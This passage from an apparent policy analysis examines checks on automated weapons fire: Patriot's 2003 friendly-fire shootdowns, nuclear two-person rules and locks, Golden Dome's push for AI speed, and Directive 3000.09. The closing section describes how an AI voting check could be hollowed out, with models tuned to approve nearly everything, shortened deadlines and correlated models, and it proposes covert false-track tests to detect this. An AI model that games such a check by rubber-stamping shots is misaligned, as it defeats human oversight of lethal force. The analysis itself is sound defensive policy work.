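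The Scud's short flight gave the Army a good reason to automate one kind of Patriot engagement, and apparent success then made automation seem safe in general. Competition in decision speed had little to do with this, since Iraq had no comparable system that fired faster than Patriot.

Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of what could happen, but it had no effect. Over the following years the Army staffed the crews with less experienced people and trained them less. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, adds that a series of tests had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft. Developers did not fully fix the fault, and the Army did not teach crews about it. Patriot's culture stressed "trusting the system without question". The change came "by degrees", without any single decision to take people out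 of the process.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado it had mistaken for an anti-radiation missile. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's only roles in that war were to stop ballistic missiles and to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Hawley's 2007 paper gives the crew less than 10 s to decide, whereas the British inquiry found that they had about a minute. The two times may be counted from different moments, but either would have been long enough for a half-second vote among models.

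Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave officers a second look at each target. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

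The second look failed because one command both prepared the launcher and authorised the shot. The officer had either forgotten this or never known it. A gate that counts models' votes would need an approval signal that no other routine action could send.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, imposed the authorisation rule that Hawley says took Patriot "out of the fight". Within a few weeks the military had gone from almost no check to one that could have disabled the defence. There were no more Iraqi missiles to stop, so nobody found out how much the new rule would have weakened the defence.

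This is strong evidence against the idea that a military never restores a check during a war. It is weaker evidence that a check would survive heavy attack. Three things made restoring it easier in 2003:

- The mistakes killed American and British aircrew, so the harm fell on the side that was firing.
- The service that imposed the rule flew aircraft in the same airspace and did not operate the launchers.
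- Iraq fired few missiles, and a Patriot battery that held its fire was unlikely to lose a city or a base.

If a hundred missiles had arrived each day, commanders might well have accepted more shootdowns. But the Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder than this one, with missiles and aircraft arriving at the same time, and still recommended giving operators more control.

The Army restored the check but had difficulty making it work well. It moved towards having a larger team in a battalion command post decide whether to fire, because it believed two people in a van were no longer enough. According to Hawley, crews testing the new arrangement in 2006 still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. The request to release the new software mostly omitted these problems.

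Even so, the restriction lasted. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority over Patriot shots, and by 2026 the Army had stopped using automatic mode. Potential enemies built faster missiles and more of them over the same two decades, which suggests that competition does not always remove checks.

### Two-person rules and coded locks

Checks on nuclear weapons have lasted even longer. Whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, the United States requires at least two authorised people to be present, each able to recognise a wrong step by the other. In a launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

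Minuteman also has something close to a quorum of two, with a veto and a timeout default of "fire". A launch normally needs commands from two separate launch centres. If only one sends the command, a timer starts, and the missiles launch when it runs out unless another centre cancels.

Members of Congress had worried about how weakly American forces were guarding nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe. In June 1962 President Kennedy signed a memorandum committing the government to buy coded locks for all the nuclear weapons it had sent or would send to NATO commands, including those in American hands.

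These checks survived although a missile could cross between the continents in about half an hour, and one from a submarine could arrive much sooner. Several features protected them:

- They took little of the available time. Turning a key takes seconds, and an order to fire can carry the unlock code, so crews do not have to ask for it separately.
- Some weapons could survive an attack. A country with missiles hidden at sea does not have to fire before the enemy's warheads land.
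- A false launch could have destroyed the country that made it, so *a* was enormous.
- The checks strengthened the president's control. They stop an officer from firing without an order, but no second person has to approve the president's own decision.
- Engineers built them into switches and locks, which crews could not remove during a crisis.

In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, a commentary on American missile defence, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) say that doctrine and law settled who has authority over nuclear weapons. They leave out the hardware, which mattered because it would have stopped someone who ignored the law.

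A concurrence rule for missile defence could have two of these features, a short delay and a gate in hardware, but it could not have the others to the same degree. A ship cannot wait until the missile has hit before defending itself, and a mistaken shot at an aircraft is a tragedy but seldom a national catastrophe. Political support would also be harder to keep, because the rule is meant to restrain leaders as well as subordinates. Presidents had good reason to want locks that only their order could open, but they might not want three models that could block that order.

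Nuclear air defence is a closer comparison, and its check was looser. In 1956 President Eisenhower approved in advance the use of nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States. The government chose advance permission over a new decision on each shot where minutes mattered most. Some of the interceptors that carried nuclear rockets had only a pilot aboard.

The locks may also have been ineffective for years. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that the Air Force kept the missiles' unlock codes set to eight zeros until 1977 so that the locks could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using that code.

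### Pressure in 2026

The largest American missile defence project is Golden Dome, which would place some of its interceptors in orbit. *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*, an Aviation Week article, reports that senior military leaders expect AI to have a key role in the project's command system. Gopalaswamy and Dant quote Golden Dome's manager, General Michael Guetlein, as saying in September that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as a threat accelerates.

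An interceptor in orbit can hit a rising missile only while the missile's engines burn and the interceptor is within range. Gopalaswamy and Dant expect a large attack to involve hundreds of launches and leave no time for a person to decide on each shot. As with Michael's 90 seconds, this argument is about how fast people can decide. If each model took half a second per track, processing 1,000 tracks one at a time would take more than eight minutes, which is far too long. With 50 processors per model, it would take 10 s. The agreement requirement would then be workable only if its designers planned for a very large raid from the start.

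Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that Guetlein's description does not specify who decides that the threat has accelerated. They also ask what happens once an enemy learns what triggers the change. An enemy could stage a feint to push the system into its most automatic setting, then send decoys or fly close to civilian aircraft to provoke mistakes. Requiring several models to agree before the system changes setting would guard against a single corrupted model at that point and would not delay later shots.

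The two work in the industry that hopes to build Golden Dome, and they support the project. They complain that the contracts so far cover interceptors, satellites and launches, but no rule connecting a sensor to a weapon. They want the government to specify the decision software that would make this connection, with open interfaces so that no single company owns it. Open interfaces would also make it easier to connect voting models from several developers, so the government could still include a concurrence rule before the design becomes difficult to change. ARI warns that this gets harder once programmes have political supporters and forces depend on them.

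Speed also matters in other projects. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a request for software that combines radar, satellite and intelligence data and produces results within 5 s of the data arriving, preferably within 2 s. The software must support uses ranging from analysts' decisions to automated workflows. It identifies threats and does not fire at them, but a panel of small models that voted in half a second would add only a quarter to the preferred delay. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports on an offensive use, AI agents for choosing targets, and on worries about who governs them.

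The Pentagon has requested almost $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Breaking Defense. It also plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command, with an initial capability by October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers, according to a memo quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). These steps do not remove any check on firing, but they create an organisation whose success depends on fielding unmanned weapons quickly.

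Counter-drone policy shows the pressure for speed most directly. In October, a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" against a fast threat (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In a memo of 5 November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

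That memo covers approvals to buy, field and use such weapons, not each shot. The delays it targets are real: Gopalaswamy and Dant describe drones flying over Langley, an air base in Virginia, on 17 nights running in December 2023 while nobody had the authority to act. A month later, a drone reached Tower 22, a base in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor before it killed three American soldiers.

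Recording every delay gives officials a reason to approve unless every wrong approval is recorded too. If a navy kept records of votes between models in the same way, each refusal would count as a risk, and developers would have a strong incentive to make their models approve. Removing a half-second vote would not have solved the problem at Langley, where the base could not establish the drones' purpose, or at Tower 22, where the difficulty was telling a hostile drone from a friendly one.

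### The rules in force

The main American rule, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It was last reissued in 2023, and Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, still treated that version as current in September.

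The directive also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against saturation attacks or attacks that leave little time to respond, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive has no rule on whether several AI models must agree, so a navy could add such a requirement and later drop it without violating or amending the directive.

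Even the directive's basic terms are in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that they should be updated because there is no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon. A concurrence rule that applied only to "autonomous weapons" would have the same problem, because a commander could avoid the vote by calling the weapon semi-autonomous.

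Rules elsewhere are no more specific. Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. At UN talks the same year, China said it would ban only autonomous weapons that met a narrow set of conditions, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. The talks began in 2014 and have not produced a binding treaty. No government has published a requirement that several models agree, so competition would more likely prevent such a rule from being adopted than cause its formal repeal.

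### Repeal and quieter erosion

Repealing the agreement requirement would at least be visible, because somebody has to sign an order, and legislators, allies or the next government can object to it. But department policy is easier to repeal than law. A requirement set by directive would last only as long as the department's leaders wanted it, so it would offer little protection if those leaders were the people it was meant to restrain.

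A rule can also stay in force but stop working. Hawley says this happened to "positive human control", which was required for Patriot for roughly 20 years. Nobody ever defined it clearly, and officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley judges that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

Witnesses made a similar point to a human rights commission of the US House of Representatives in September 2026. Oliverio quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said AI in Ukraine had cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes, and questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could spot a bad recommendation in time. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged legislators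 to ask whether anyone could audit a system's decisions afterwards.

Models would not get tired or bored, so voting between them would not deteriorate in quite the way human supervision does, though it could lose its value in other ways.

Waivers are the most obvious way competition could remove the agreement requirement. ARI's proposed five-second minimum for human decisions would allow commanders to waive it, and a concurrence rule would probably need a similar power. A waiver that names one ship and expires after a day is a limited exception, but if commanders renew it every day for a year, the fleet has no rule in practice. Parliament or Congress would need to know how many engagements took place under waivers, as well as how many waivers were issued.

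An engineer could also weaken the rule by shortening the deadline. With the three models that each averaged 1 s, two votes arrive within 5 s in more than 99.9% of cases, but within half a second in only 34%. If the timeout default is "fire", a half-second deadline means that about two-thirds of shots go ahead before two models have answered, although the written rule still requires a vote.

The models could become less independent. One developer might buy another, or two might build on the same underlying model. To save time, engineers might give every model the ship's merged track instead of separate sensor data. The system would still require three votes, but the number of independent judgements behind them would fall towards one.

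Finally, developers could tune the models to approve almost everything, and the navy might have trouble detecting this from its records. If 1% of proposed shots are wrong, a quorum that catches nearly all wrong shots and blocks almost no right ones would refuse about two of 200 proposals. A quorum that approves everything would refuse none, but chance alone could explain that difference.

Testers could detect this by feeding the models false tracks at unannounced times, with the launchers disconnected. If the quorum should catch 97% of wrong shots, it should block about 48 of 50 planted ones. If it blocked only 20, testers would know the check was failing long before enough real mistakes had accumulated to show it. An office outside the chain of command would have to run the tests and publish at least the pass rate, since a commander under pressure to shoot faster has little reason to check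 whether the vote still blocks wrong shots.
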